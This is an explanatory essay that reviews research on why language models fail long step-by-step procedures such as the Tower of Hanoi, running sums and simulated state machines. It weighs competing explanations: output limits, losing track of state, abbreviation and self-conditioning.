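On this estimate 64,000 tokens are enough for only six or seven disks, close to where accuracy collapsed. But commenters pointed out that the models didn't write their lists that way. The text also gave a figure of 5 tokens per move when the formula used 10. In the revised version, Lawsen assumes that the model writes the list once:

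tokens ≈ 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) + a fixed overhead

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list, at 10 per move |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

The largest puzzle whose solution fits into 64,000 tokens has 12 disks. A model could write out the eight-disk solution 25 times before reaching that limit.

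Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, estimate 8 tokens per move and also put the limit at about 13 disks. They say this matches the reported failures, but those began at seven or eight disks. They add that thinking uses part of the allowance, perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 tokens. Even the higher figure leaves just enough room for 12 disks.

The output limit therefore guarantees failure on the largest puzzles but can't explain failure on the smaller ones. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also note that the first wrong move came at around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight disks, and at around move 100 of the 1,023 needed for ten. In the revision, Lawsen accepts that accuracy collapsed well before the limit, but argues that the models stopped early because they misjudged how much they could write.

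### Cannot fit, loses its place, or stops early

Some evidence suggests that models do stop early. Lawsen cites a replication, posted on Twitter, in which a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." According to The Decoder, Lawrence Chan of the AI evaluation group METR regards this kind of behaviour as a sign of good judgement, since few people would want to write out thousands of moves by hand either.

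Stopping early may well be good judgement, but it is also a failure to follow the instruction, because the prompt asked for the complete list. If a model could write 255 correct moves but stops after 40, it has executed everything it attempted, so its reply is not evidence of weak execution. A test of instruction following could fairly count the reply against the model, even if the model understood the instruction.

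An incomplete or wrong list can therefore have at least three causes, and they should leave different traces.

| Cause | What the reply should look like | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| The list does not fit | Correct moves that break off at the output limit, perhaps in the middle of a move | A higher limit |
| The model loses its place | A wrong or illegal move, often followed by many more | Showing the model where the disks are |
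| The model abbreviates | Correct moves, then a remark, an ellipsis or a program, far below the limit | Forbidding abbreviation, or asking for the next few moves |

One reply can show more than one of these. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a reply from Qwen3-4B, a small model, to a seven-disk puzzle. The first 22 moves were correct, but move 23 was an invalid move of disk 5 when the smallest disk should have moved. The model then wrote 40 more lines, including further invalid moves, and stopped at move 63 of the required 127, stating that every disk had reached the last peg. Checking only the length of the list would show that the model stopped early but would miss the error 40 moves before.

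The early first errors that Shojaee and colleagues reported also suggest that models lost their place. A list with an illegal move at position 40 would have failed even if the model had written it out to the end. But the explanations can overlap. A model might treat the full solution as too long to work through, skip most of the thinking, and write a list without tracking the disks. That would produce both an early error and the drop in thinking near the collapse. The wrong move would then be an execution error caused by the decision not to do the working.

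We can't tell from the published results how often this happened. Shojaee and colleagues kept only replies in the requested format, which may have removed some of the clearest refusals, and they don't say how many they discarded. A model's own explanation isn't conclusive either, because the model may write that it is stopping to save space at a point where it would have gone wrong anyway. The obvious check is to tell the model to continue and see whether its next moves are correct.

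### Programs, tools and an impossible puzzle

Lawsen also changed the task by asking the models to write a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks, rather than list the moves themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

This supports what the supplied-algorithm experiment suggested, that the models knew the method, but it doesn't show that they could carry it out. The program is a few lines long and appears in many textbooks, and a computer does all 32,767 moves. Lawsen's comment concludes that the models' reasoning is intact, which may be right if reasoning means knowing how to solve the puzzle, but the new prompt doesn't measure execution.

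Khan and colleagues argue more broadly that the models fail at execution because the test confines them to writing text, and that a capable problem solver would hand the repetitive part to a computer. Their demonstrations use River Crossing, another of the four puzzles, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Without tools, o4-mini could not solve the puzzle with five pairs and a three-person boat, and it sometimes labeled solvable puzzles impossible. With a Python interpreter, both o4-mini and GPT-4o solved the five-pair puzzle by running a search.

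With 20 pairs and a four-person boat, a full search was no longer practical. GPT-4o ran a faulty plan and returned its invalid result. O4-mini simulated its plan, found that it failed, and replaced it with one that worked. So the tool helped with execution but did not guarantee a good plan. Shojaee and colleagues answer that a teacher who asks a student to solve an integral by hand already knows the result and wants to see whether the student can do it. Both sides can be right, because a tool should be provided when the goal is to solve the puzzle but not when it is to measure how reliably a model follows steps.

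The objection about River Crossing is correct. Shojaee and colleagues included unsolvable puzzles, with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, and scored the models as failing them. They now restrict the analysis to fewer than six pairs. They reply that the models already failed at three pairs, which need only 11 crossings, and typically made their first mistake around the fourth crossing.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, yet it reliably solved 100 pairs with a four-person boat, which takes up to 200 crossings. That is nearly as many moves as an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, so a long answer alone is not enough to make a model fail.

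The two long answers differ in what the model has to keep track of. With a four-person boat, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back repeatedly, and only which pairs are on which side changes. In the Tower of Hanoi, the next move depends on a changing arrangement of disks. This comparison fits the idea that tracking the state is the hard part, although the models also had to find both solutions themselves.

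### Asking for a few moves at a time

If a model fails because it can't or won't write a long list of moves, asking for a few at a time should help. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on three to ten disks, with ten trials at each size. Each prompt gave the current position and asked for a fixed number of moves, and the next prompt started from the resulting position. Success still declined as they added disks, and the model failed consistently from about eight disks.

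This is strong evidence against the output limit, and fairly strong evidence against a reluctance to write long answers. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in the structure of the puzzle. But they reused the original prompts with small changes, apparently without the supplied algorithm. A model that starts in the middle of the puzzle has to work out from the pegs alone which part of the solution it has reached, whereas a model that writes the whole list at once can look back at its earlier moves. Asking for a few moves at a time therefore removes the need for long answers but may add a planning problem.

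They also had two copies of the model take turns. The pair did worse and started having trouble at only four disks. In most trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal. A model that had merely lost track of the disks should have broken the rules more often.

Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks for Deterministic Games*, removed the need to track the disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 made one move at a time by calling a program, which blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. Each prompt also contained the full history of moves. Accuracy collapsed at fewer disks than when the same models wrote the whole solution in one reply. The models got stuck in loops. With eight disks, when they returned to a position, they repeated an earlier sequence of moves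 about 40 percent of the time.

Su and colleagues set the puzzle up as a search and don't appear to have given the models a procedure, so their result may be weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that models fail because they lose the state. They suggest that a model writing the whole solution may reproduce it from its training data, which is harder when it must respond to one position at a time. We would expect a model to loop if it has the disk positions but no method for choosing the next move. The exact point of collapse is also uncertain, because the study relies on single runs of two models.

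### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, also asked for one move at a time, but they gave the model a rule that settles every move:

- At the start, and after any move of a larger disk, disk 1 goes one peg clockwise.
- Straight after disk 1 has moved, a larger disk must move, and the puzzle allows only one such move.

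For an even number of disks, this rule produces the same shortest solution as the recursive algorithm. It doesn't require keeping track of unfinished tasks, because the previous move and the current position determine the next move. Each call to the model contained only the rules, those two pieces of information and an instruction to return the next move and the resulting position. A program then passed that position to the next call.

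They first measured how often the model got a single move wrong. For GPT-4.1 mini, a relatively small model that does not think before answering, the error rate was around one in a thousand and stayed about the same as the number of disks increased. So when the model has a rule to apply, a position with 20 disks is barely harder than one with a few. This counts against the view that models fail on larger puzzles because of the puzzles' structure, at least when they don't have to find the next move themselves.

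An error rate of one in a thousand is still hopeless for 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson and colleagues therefore asked for several independent answers to each step and accepted one only when it led every other answer by k votes. If the model is right with probability p and errors are independent, the worst case is that all wrong answers agree with each other. The vote then succeeds with probability

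1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999 and a lead of two votes, the chance of an error on one step is about one in a million, so a run of a million moves would be flawless only about 35 percent of the time. With a lead of three, the chance of an error falls to about one in a billion, and the whole run should succeed 99.9 percent of the time. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three. They also discarded badly formatted answers and any longer than 750 tokens, since long answers were wrong much more often. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake.

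The million-move run needed voting, but a much shorter run could have done without it. At 99.9 percent accuracy per move, a model would complete 77 percent of eight-disk puzzles and 36 percent of ten-disk puzzles without voting. Presenting each step separately, with a simple rule, would probably have been enough to get past the point where the models tested by Shojaee and colleagues collapsed. One of those models, o3-mini, had the lowest error rate per move of the proprietary models that Meyerson and colleagues compared.

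Step 10,241 needed 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the third peg's list began with disk 14 and ended with disk 2. In two of the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model treated disk 14 as the top disk, although it had correctly treated the last disk listed as the top of another peg. In both answers, it then moved disk 13 onto the third peg, on top of disk 2.

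This might count as a slip, since the model had just used the right convention, or as a misreading, since the prompt only implies the order through an example. The two explanations can be hard to tell apart even in a single step with nothing to remember.

### What success in small steps implies

Meyerson and colleagues show that a model can apply this rule correctly at almost any point in the puzzle. If such a model still fails to write out the whole solution, the cause can't be an inability to understand the rule or make a single move, so the failure must depend on doing many moves together. This favours execution over misunderstanding as the main explanation, and it fits the supplied-algorithm experiment, in which knowing the method was not enough.

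Splitting the task into separate calls removes several possible causes of failure at once. A reply with one move can't exceed the output limit, and there is no long list to abbreviate. The model receives the position instead of having to track it, and its earlier output can't interfere. Each call also repeats the rule. If a model drifts towards a wrong version of the rule during a long reply, repeating it would fix that as effectively as supplying the position fixes a lost position.

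A better test would change these one at a time, using the same model and the same rule. Researchers could ask for one long reply in which the model writes the position of every disk after each move. In another version, they could leave out the positions and repeat the rule every 50 moves. If writing the positions removed most of the errors and repeating the rule did not, the model had probably been losing track of where the disks were. If repeating the rule helped more, the errors would look much more like a failure to keep following the instructions.

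## The running-sum test: giving the model the plan and the facts

In the Tower of Hanoi experiments, it was hard to know whether a model was using the algorithm in its prompt. Sinha and colleagues avoid this problem with a task that leaves the model almost nothing to work out. The model adds up numbers from a list in an order the user specifies.

Sinha and colleagues use the example of booking a flight to distinguish planning, knowledge and execution. Planning is deciding to check the times, then the baggage allowance, then the reviews. Knowledge covers the facts about each flight and how they bear on the choice. Execution is a chain of small operations, each of which retrieves one piece of information and combines it with the results so far. Sinha and colleagues think the models in the Tower of Hanoi experiments failed at execution.

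### Three turns by hand

The prompt provides the knowledge, a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the user provides the plan by naming one or more of these words. The model must look up their values, add them to the running total, and reply with only the new total.

Here are three turns with one word each, using values from the prompt that Sinha and colleagues print. The last column shows a model that makes one mistake.

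| Turn | Word | Value | Correct total | Model's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 | 67 |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 | 3 |

The model makes a mistake in turn 2. In turn 3 it correctly subtracts 64 from 67, so its total is wrong but its update is right. *Turn accuracy* is the share of runs in which the update in a given turn is right, whatever the previous total was, so this run gets credit for turns 1 and 3. Under task accuracy, a run gets credit for a turn only if it has made no mistakes so far, so this run gets credit only for turn 1.

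With one word per turn, step accuracy and turn accuracy are the same. With two words, a turn contains two steps, but the model reports only the total after both. A model that received "alarm" and "coach" together and misread their values as 98 and −41 would still give the correct total, 57, and both errors would go unnoticed. Sinha and colleagues chose a wide range of values so that a later mistake would be unlikely to cancel an earlier one.

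Naming the words matters because a model that has to choose its own next step can go wrong in choosing it rather than in carrying it out. *Debugging code world models* (2026) found this in models trained to predict what programs do. Most of their apparent failures to track a set of shuffled items over long runs began when a model wrote the wrong next command. When given the correct commands, the models tracked the items correctly for hundreds of steps.

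### Ruling out other causes

All the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested, except the smallest in each family, got the first turn right almost every time. This shows that they could use the dictionary, but it is only weak evidence that they had interpreted the rule correctly. Because the total starts at zero, the first correct answer is the value of the first word, so a model that misread the task and reported each word's value without adding would also pass. The worked examples in the prompt make that misreading unlikely, and a model that gets several totals right in a row can't have made it.

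Sinha and colleagues also tested the parts of the task separately. Models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only looked up words, and also when they only added two numbers. In a third version, the user gave the number itself instead of a word, and the model added it to its running total. Accuracy declined slowly in this version but stayed well above accuracy on the full task.

The researchers conclude that managing the state is the main source of errors. The third version supports this, since the model still gets worse over time with nothing to look up. But adding a nearly perfect lookup made a large difference, which it shouldn't have if lookup and updating failed independently. Part of the difficulty seems to be doing both at once. In these runs the model had to answer without writing out any working, so it had to find the value and add it before writing the first digit.

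The running total also tends to get further from zero. After 50 turns it is typically a few hundred above or below, so a late addition is somewhat harder than an early one.

Some of the format failures, which Sinha and colleagues count separately, happened because the model ran out of space, not because it ignored the format. Once a conversation fills a model's *context window*, the maximum amount of text it can handle at once, the model can no longer give a valid reply. With ten words per turn, this raised Gemma3-12B's format failure rate to 100 percent. Gemma3-4B also filled its context window in long runs, but its accuracy had dropped much earlier.

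The overall format failure rate of about 0.1 would matter in a long run. If each reply had an independent 10% chance of failing, more than half of all runs would contain a failure by turn 7. The failures would affect fewer runs if they were concentrated in a few models, and Sinha and colleagues found that smaller models were more prone to them.

A model can also fail to follow the format because it has lost the state. Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, asked models to count identical symbols and reply with a single number. Of 9,797 replies, 501 contained no valid single number. Some were blank, and others repeated the prompt or contained scraps of code. Dai and Fan report that models followed instructions less well when they lost count, so tallying format failures separately may not isolate a different cause.

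### How long the models lasted

With one word per turn and no thinking, even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main comparison, fell below 50 percent task accuracy within 15 turns. By the horizon formula, its accuracy averaged no more than about 95.5 percent per turn. In both families, larger models stayed accurate for more turns. The dictionary was in the prompt, so the larger models' greater knowledge can't explain this advantage.

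Taking a vote among several answers helped Gemma3-12B only slightly. Voting worked very well in the million-move Tower of Hanoi run, but there the model was right about 99.9 percent of the time and received the correct position at every step. Voting removes scattered errors but does little when a model tends to repeat the same mistake, as Gemma3-12B may have done.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) argues that compounding errors don't justify general pessimism. In that study, a model executes MD5, a standard function that scrambles data in many dependent steps, through a long sequence of tool calls, with repeated answers used to make the basic operations reliable. Whether errors compound badly depends on how the run is set up as well as on the model.

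### Rewriting the history

Turn accuracy in the running sum fell as the runs went on, though it should stay level if each turn carries the same independent risk of error. Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations. Models might get worse as the conversation gets longer, whatever it contains, or they might be subject to *self-conditioning*, in which a model is more likely to make new mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes.

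To separate them, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Every version of the conversation had the same number of turns, so only the share of errors differed.

When every earlier reply was correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at turn 1. That drop comes from length, or from something that changes with it, such as the size of the numbers. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong earlier replies rose. Length reduced accuracy less in larger models. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they still got worse when the history contained errors.

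This is good evidence that the errors themselves do harm, because length can't explain a difference between conversations of equal length. The kind of harm is less clear. Errors in the context are known to make models copy old answers. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that when models chose a wrong multiple-choice answer, more than 75 percent of the time it was a mistake already in the context. But those models were answering the same question again, while each turn of the running sum normally needs a new total, so simple copying is an unlikely explanation here.

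Sinha and colleagues compare self-conditioning to the way models learn from examples in a prompt. A run of correct totals serves as examples of the task the model is supposed to do, while a run of wrong totals serves as examples of a task in which the answers don't follow from the words. After a run of wrong totals, the model might become worse at adding, or it might begin to continue the pattern of unreliable answers, which would be closer to a change in how it interprets the task than to a slip in arithmetic.

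A smaller complication is that turn accuracy counts some corrections as wrong updates. If a model notices an old mistake and returns to the true total, it has correctly given the sum of all turns, as instructed, but its answer doesn't follow from its previous total. This probably mattered little for models that had to answer at once, with no room to check earlier turns.

If errors in the history do harm, removing them should help. Sinha and colleagues tried a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns, and Gemma3-12B stayed accurate for more turns as the window got smaller. The model can still do the task with a short window because it needs only the last total and the next word to continue. But a smaller window removes old errors, shortens the conversation and brings the original instructions closer to the current turn, so the improvement could come from any of these changes.

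Correcting the history can backfire when a mistake has effects outside the conversation. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied agents that had entered a wrong value in a planning task. The next model got 66 percent of the remaining entries right when a note gave it the correct value, compared with 51 percent when the note was uninformative. Rewriting the record as if the agent had entered the correct value lowered the share from 50 to 44 percent, because the wrong value remained outside the conversation. In the running sum, the total exists only in the conversation, so correcting the last reply also corrects the total.

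Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic work, using existing notes on failed agent runs. They judged that about 20 percent of the failures in GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled it. The figure was 48 percent for ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a simulated home, and 33 percent for WebShop, an online shopping test. They acknowledge that these are rough estimates, because whether a step in such a task was correct is often a matter of opinion.

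### What thinking changed

Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Training with rewards for correct answers may have made these models less likely to continue whatever pattern they see. Or the models may do better because the software deletes their thinking from earlier turns, so they consider each turn afresh. The researchers read the thinking and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

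A model that ignores its last total has to get the sum from somewhere else, presumably by adding up all the words again. Wrong totals would then not affect it, because it would no longer be carrying a total from turn to turn. This is a good way to do the task, but the test would no longer be measuring the procedure under study.

Writing out the steps does not by itself prevent self-conditioning. The Gemma3 models still showed it when Sinha and colleagues asked them to reason step by step and gave them a history of written reasoning that contained errors. Asking models to check their previous total before each turn helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text filled the context window sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from the checks and sometimes made mistakes in them.

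Thinking doesn't protect models from every kind of error in the context, either. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a problem along with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B scored 65 percent when given no solutions, 41 percent with one wrong solution and 30 percent with two. The scores of the strongest proprietary models fell much less. Telling the models outright that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect.

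These results don't contradict the running-sum finding, because the tasks differ. A model may be tempted to follow a wrong solution because it addresses the same problem the model is working on, but it can ignore an old total if it adds up the words again. The results do suggest limiting the claim that "thinking fixes self-conditioning" to the running-sum task, and perhaps to tasks like it.

Models also have a limit on how far they can count. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models a row of identical items and asked how many there were. The median model began to miscount at about 50 items, and none counted reliably beyond 627. In 77 models that could run with thinking on or off, turning it on did not change the median limit but used 224 times as many tokens.

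Three of the models did much better on tasks with a running value, such as a total, that they could write down and find again. A count of identical items is harder to record, because a note such as "30 so far" doesn't show which item was the thirtieth. Thinking may therefore help with the running sum partly because each word gives the model a place to resume from.

### How many steps in one turn

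Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn by finding the longest list it summed correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add up no more than six words. With thinking, the leading models of 2025 could add up many more.

| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
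| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 9,750 words, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's about one in 540. The gap between Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4 is less meaningful because Sinha and colleagues ran only 20 to 50 trials per frontier model. With 50 trials and a true success rate of 80 percent, the measured rate has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points.

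These figures are for models now several generations old, and their successors seem to have no published results on this test. The blog post *AI Hedonic Treadmill* (2025) reports an informal multi-turn run of 500 steps with thinking, in which GLM-4 32B was fully correct 93 percent of the time and GPT-OSS 120B 49 percent. The post mentions a possible technical problem with one of the other models, so the post's scores are only a rough guide.

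The word "steps" is also a little misleading. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and the order of addition doesn't affect the sum. In principle, a model could look up all the words at once and add their values in a few layers, however long the list is. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Current models couldn't do this for more than a few words, but a future model might learn to, and its score would be weak evidence that it can carry out a long sequence.

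They argue that the multi-turn version avoids this problem because the words arrive one at a time. This holds for a model that updates its last total. But by turn 100 all the words are in the conversation, and a model could instead add them up from the start, as the thinking models may have been doing.

To make the task harder to do in parallel, the researchers replaced the numbers with two-by-two matrices (tables of numbers) and asked for a running product. The order of multiplication matters, so the model can't rearrange the steps freely. No model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, which helped considerably. But each product takes eight multiplications and four additions, and the numbers soon become long, so models can again fail because the individual steps are hard. The running sum was meant to remove that cause of failure.

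Total length was also a poor measure of difficulty. When Sinha and colleagues kept the number of words the same but divided them into turns differently, Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns. Gemma3-12B did best with very short or very long turns and badly with those in between. Sinha and colleagues also note that doing well at the running sum is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, because these involve many possible actions and often more than one good plan.

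### Whether the rule still applies at turn 50

Success in the first few turns shows that a model interpreted the rule correctly at that point. Attributing a mistake at turn 50 to execution also requires assuming that the model is still working from the same rule. Sinha and colleagues' three categories have no obvious place for a model that stops applying an instruction. Because the plan and the facts are still in the prompt, its mistake counts as an execution error by elimination.

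The size of a wrong answer can help show whether the model lost track of the sum or forgot an instruction. For example, if the last total was 57 and the next word is "doubt", worth −64, the right answer is −7.

| Reply | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| −17 | The model made an arithmetic slip of ten |
| 25 | It used the value of "cable", −32 |
| 57 | It repeated the old total |
| −64 | It lost the total and started again from zero, or stopped adding and reported the word's value |

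The last reply fits both explanations, but the next turn could distinguish them. If the next word is "adult", worth 84, a model that has lost the total but kept the rule should answer 20, while one that has stopped adding should answer 84. Turn accuracy would count the 20 as correct and the 84 as wrong, but would not show why. Sinha and colleagues broke the task into parts but did not classify the errors this way.

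Sinha and colleagues found evidence in their own study that models can stop following an instruction. When they told models to reason step by step but left the earlier reasoning out of the conversation, the models stopped reasoning after a few turns. The instruction was still in the prompt, but the history contained only answers, and the models copied that format. The researchers had to keep the reasoning in the history so that the models would not "forget" the instruction.

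*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result from comparing conversations with and without the model's own earlier replies. Keeping the replies lowered GPT-4o-mini's success in the final turn from 89.6 to 68.8 percent. Mistral-7B tended to keep treating the information as incomplete in the final turn, when it should have answered.

Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, suggest that asking the model at turn 50 what the rule is wouldn't settle much. In their conversations, the user sets a lasting rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and then asks questions that invite a longer answer. At a chosen turn, they made two copies of the conversation and had the model answer the next question in one and state the rule in the other. In 88.6 percent of the failures, the model could state the rule but did not apply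 it.

The questions encouraged replies that broke the rule, whereas a request to look up "doubt" does not. The failure was not a lost sum or, in the usual sense, a forgotten instruction. Length wasn't the main cause either, since the average share of successful replies across seven models was 90.9 percent at turn 3 and 90.0 percent at turn 12.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Serval gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records with thinking turned off. The rules appeared only once, at the start. For each new record, the model had to copy a code in capitals, add two numbers and write how many records it had processed. If the code had already appeared, the model had to say so instead of giving the sum. Serval scored these parts separately.

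The counter had no errors in 8,000 steps. Errors in copying the code and adding stayed between about four and five per thousand steps, though the data don't rule out a modest rise. The model got worse at recognising repeated codes after step 200, partly because some late repeats were of codes from much earlier. So it was still applying most of its instructions hundreds of steps after reading them. The counter is easier than a running sum, since it only goes up by one, and Serval draws no conclusion from the counter's stability alone.

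Serval then added 10 to the correct count in one of the model's own replies. In all 20 runs the model kept following the rule but continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a reminder of the correct count came before each later record, the model returned to the right value in all 20 runs, usually after one step.

When Serval instead repeated the rules before every record, the model made a mistake about repeated codes within the first 25 steps in all eight runs, and the counter also failed in six of them. At least for the counter, restoring the state worked where repeating the rules did not. This is close to the comparison missing from the Tower of Hanoi experiments, though it comes from one small model and the two reminders differed in length.

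## Simulated machines: finding the rule and keeping the state

Serval's ledger had only a handful of rules, and the same ones applied to nearly every record. Other procedures have dozens of rules. A refund policy, for example, might have a separate clause for each kind of purchase, so a model has to find the right clause before applying it. Even if the model understands every clause and remembers exactly where it is in the procedure, it may mistakenly apply the clause one line above the right one.

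Researchers can use simulated machines, which consist only of a table of rules and a state, to study why language models fail long procedures. At each step, the model finds the rule that matches the current state, applies it, and carries the result into the next step.

### Two small machines

A *finite-state machine* is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each action moves it to a new state or leaves it where it is, and a table of rules, called *transitions*, gives the result for every combination of state and action. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) uses nouns for the states and adjectives for the actions, so that a model can't guess a transition from the meaning of the words. Here is such a machine with three states and two actions, which makes six transitions.

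| Current state | After "red" | After "fast" |
|---|---|---|
| cat | desk | cat |
| desk | lamp | cat |
| lamp | cat | desk |

If the machine starts at "cat", the actions red, red, fast take it to "desk", then "lamp", then back to "desk". The same action can have different effects in different states, so the model needs both the current state and the action to find the right rule. But it only has to remember one word, the current state, from one step to the next.

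A *Turing machine* also has a tape, a row of cells that it can read and change, with as much blank space as it needs. Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026), in *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, give an example that turns every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. It starts in state A and has three rules:

- If the cell contains 0, write 1, move right and stay in state A.
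- If the cell contains 1, write 0, move right and stay in state A.
- If the cell is blank, leave it blank, move right and go to state B, which means stop.

We can show the machine's position by writing the state's letter in front of the cell it is reading. Starting from A110, the machine goes through 0A10, 00A0 and 001A, then stops. A model that simulates this machine has to keep track of the whole tape and the position as well as the state.

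### What a transformer can do in principle

Nearly all large language models are *transformers*, neural networks that pass each token through a fixed number of layers. A transformer can therefore do only a limited amount of sequential computation before it produces the next token, however many actions the prompt contains. The tasks this rules out depend on how the actions change the state. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks four kinds of change from easiest to hardest to track.

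| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Set a value once | x is 4 |
| Overwrite a value | x is 4, and later x is 2 |
| Change a value based on its old value | add 5 to x |
| Swap values | exchange x and y |

If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer can solve every problem involving swaps, for inputs of any length, without writing intermediate steps. Under stricter assumptions about numerical precision, transformers can't even solve every problem involving overwriting.

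Writing down the state after each action removes this limit for finite-state machines, because the next state then depends on a single rule. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a language model can simulate any finite-state machine with a context of only two tokens, one for the current state and one for the action. Lima and colleagues also cite Li and colleagues, who argue that transformers need written steps to do long sequential computations.

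Turing machines are harder because their tapes have no fixed length. A system that can simulate all of them is *Turing-complete*, meaning it can carry out any computation a computer can. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves this property for transformers that write intermediate steps, under certain conditions. The basic proof covers inputs made of one repeated symbol and a few similar cases. For arbitrary inputs, the transformer also needs *relative positional encoding*, which represents how far apart two tokens are.

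Earlier proofs made other assumptions. According to the survey in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Pérez and colleagues proved Turing completeness in 2021 for a design with separate parts for reading and writing. Merrill and Sabharwal later extended the result to transformers without a separate reading part, but changed some of the network's details. All such results also require unlimited room for writing. *Computability of Agentic Systems* shows that a model with a finite context is only equivalent to a very large finite-state machine.

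These theorems prove only that suitable weights (the numbers that training adjusts) exist, so they are little help in predicting how reliable a real model will be. The two-token proof, for instance, defines the model's output to match the machine's table. A trained model has to learn such weights from text, and it may instead learn weights that give the right output 99 percent of the time, which isn't enough for a long run.

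*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives a clear example of this gap. Olmo-3-Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model, combines transformer layers with layers that update a running memory. In principle, this design can track any number of swaps without written steps, but after ordinary training the model performed at chance at every length tested. Small models of similar designs did learn swaps when the researchers trained them only on that task, using problems with up to 256 changes, but they lost accuracy on much longer problems.

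### Eighty rules arranged in two ways

Samiei and colleagues put a machine's complete list of transitions in the prompt. In each turn, the user gives an action and the model replies with the new state. Turn accuracy and task accuracy mean much the same as in the running-sum test. With four states and five actions, larger Qwen models did better than smaller ones, but even the largest, Qwen3-235B, reached only about 50 percent task accuracy. The smaller models' turn accuracy fell over time, which Samiei and colleagues attribute to self-conditioning.

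They then compared two machines with 80 transitions each, one with 2 states and 40 actions and the other with 40 states and 2 actions. After 50 steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and fast Google model, had a task accuracy of about 50 percent on the two-state machine and 100 percent on the 40-state machine. Qwen3-235B also did much better with 40 states.

Samiei and colleagues conclude that the models had trouble finding the rule, not remembering the state. In the two-state machine, the model has to pick out one of 40 very similar rules that begin with the same state, whereas in the 40-state machine only two rules begin with any given state. The researchers recommend designing workflows with many simple decisions instead of a few complicated ones.

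The 50 percent figure is hard to interpret because the paper describes task accuracy in two ways. One requires only the model's current state to be correct, while the other also requires every earlier turn to be correct. Under the stricter description, half the runs had no mistakes, which implies an accuracy of about 98.6 percent per step (0.5 to the power 1/50). Under the looser one, 50 percent is what random guessing would give, since there are only two states.

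A model that scores 50 percent on the current-state count may be tracking the state even worse than that score suggests. If Samiei and colleagues drew the transitions at random, about half the actions would lead to the same next state from both states. A model in the wrong state would then often return to the correct one by luck within a step or two. To stay at 50 percent despite this, it would have to get about half its single steps wrong.

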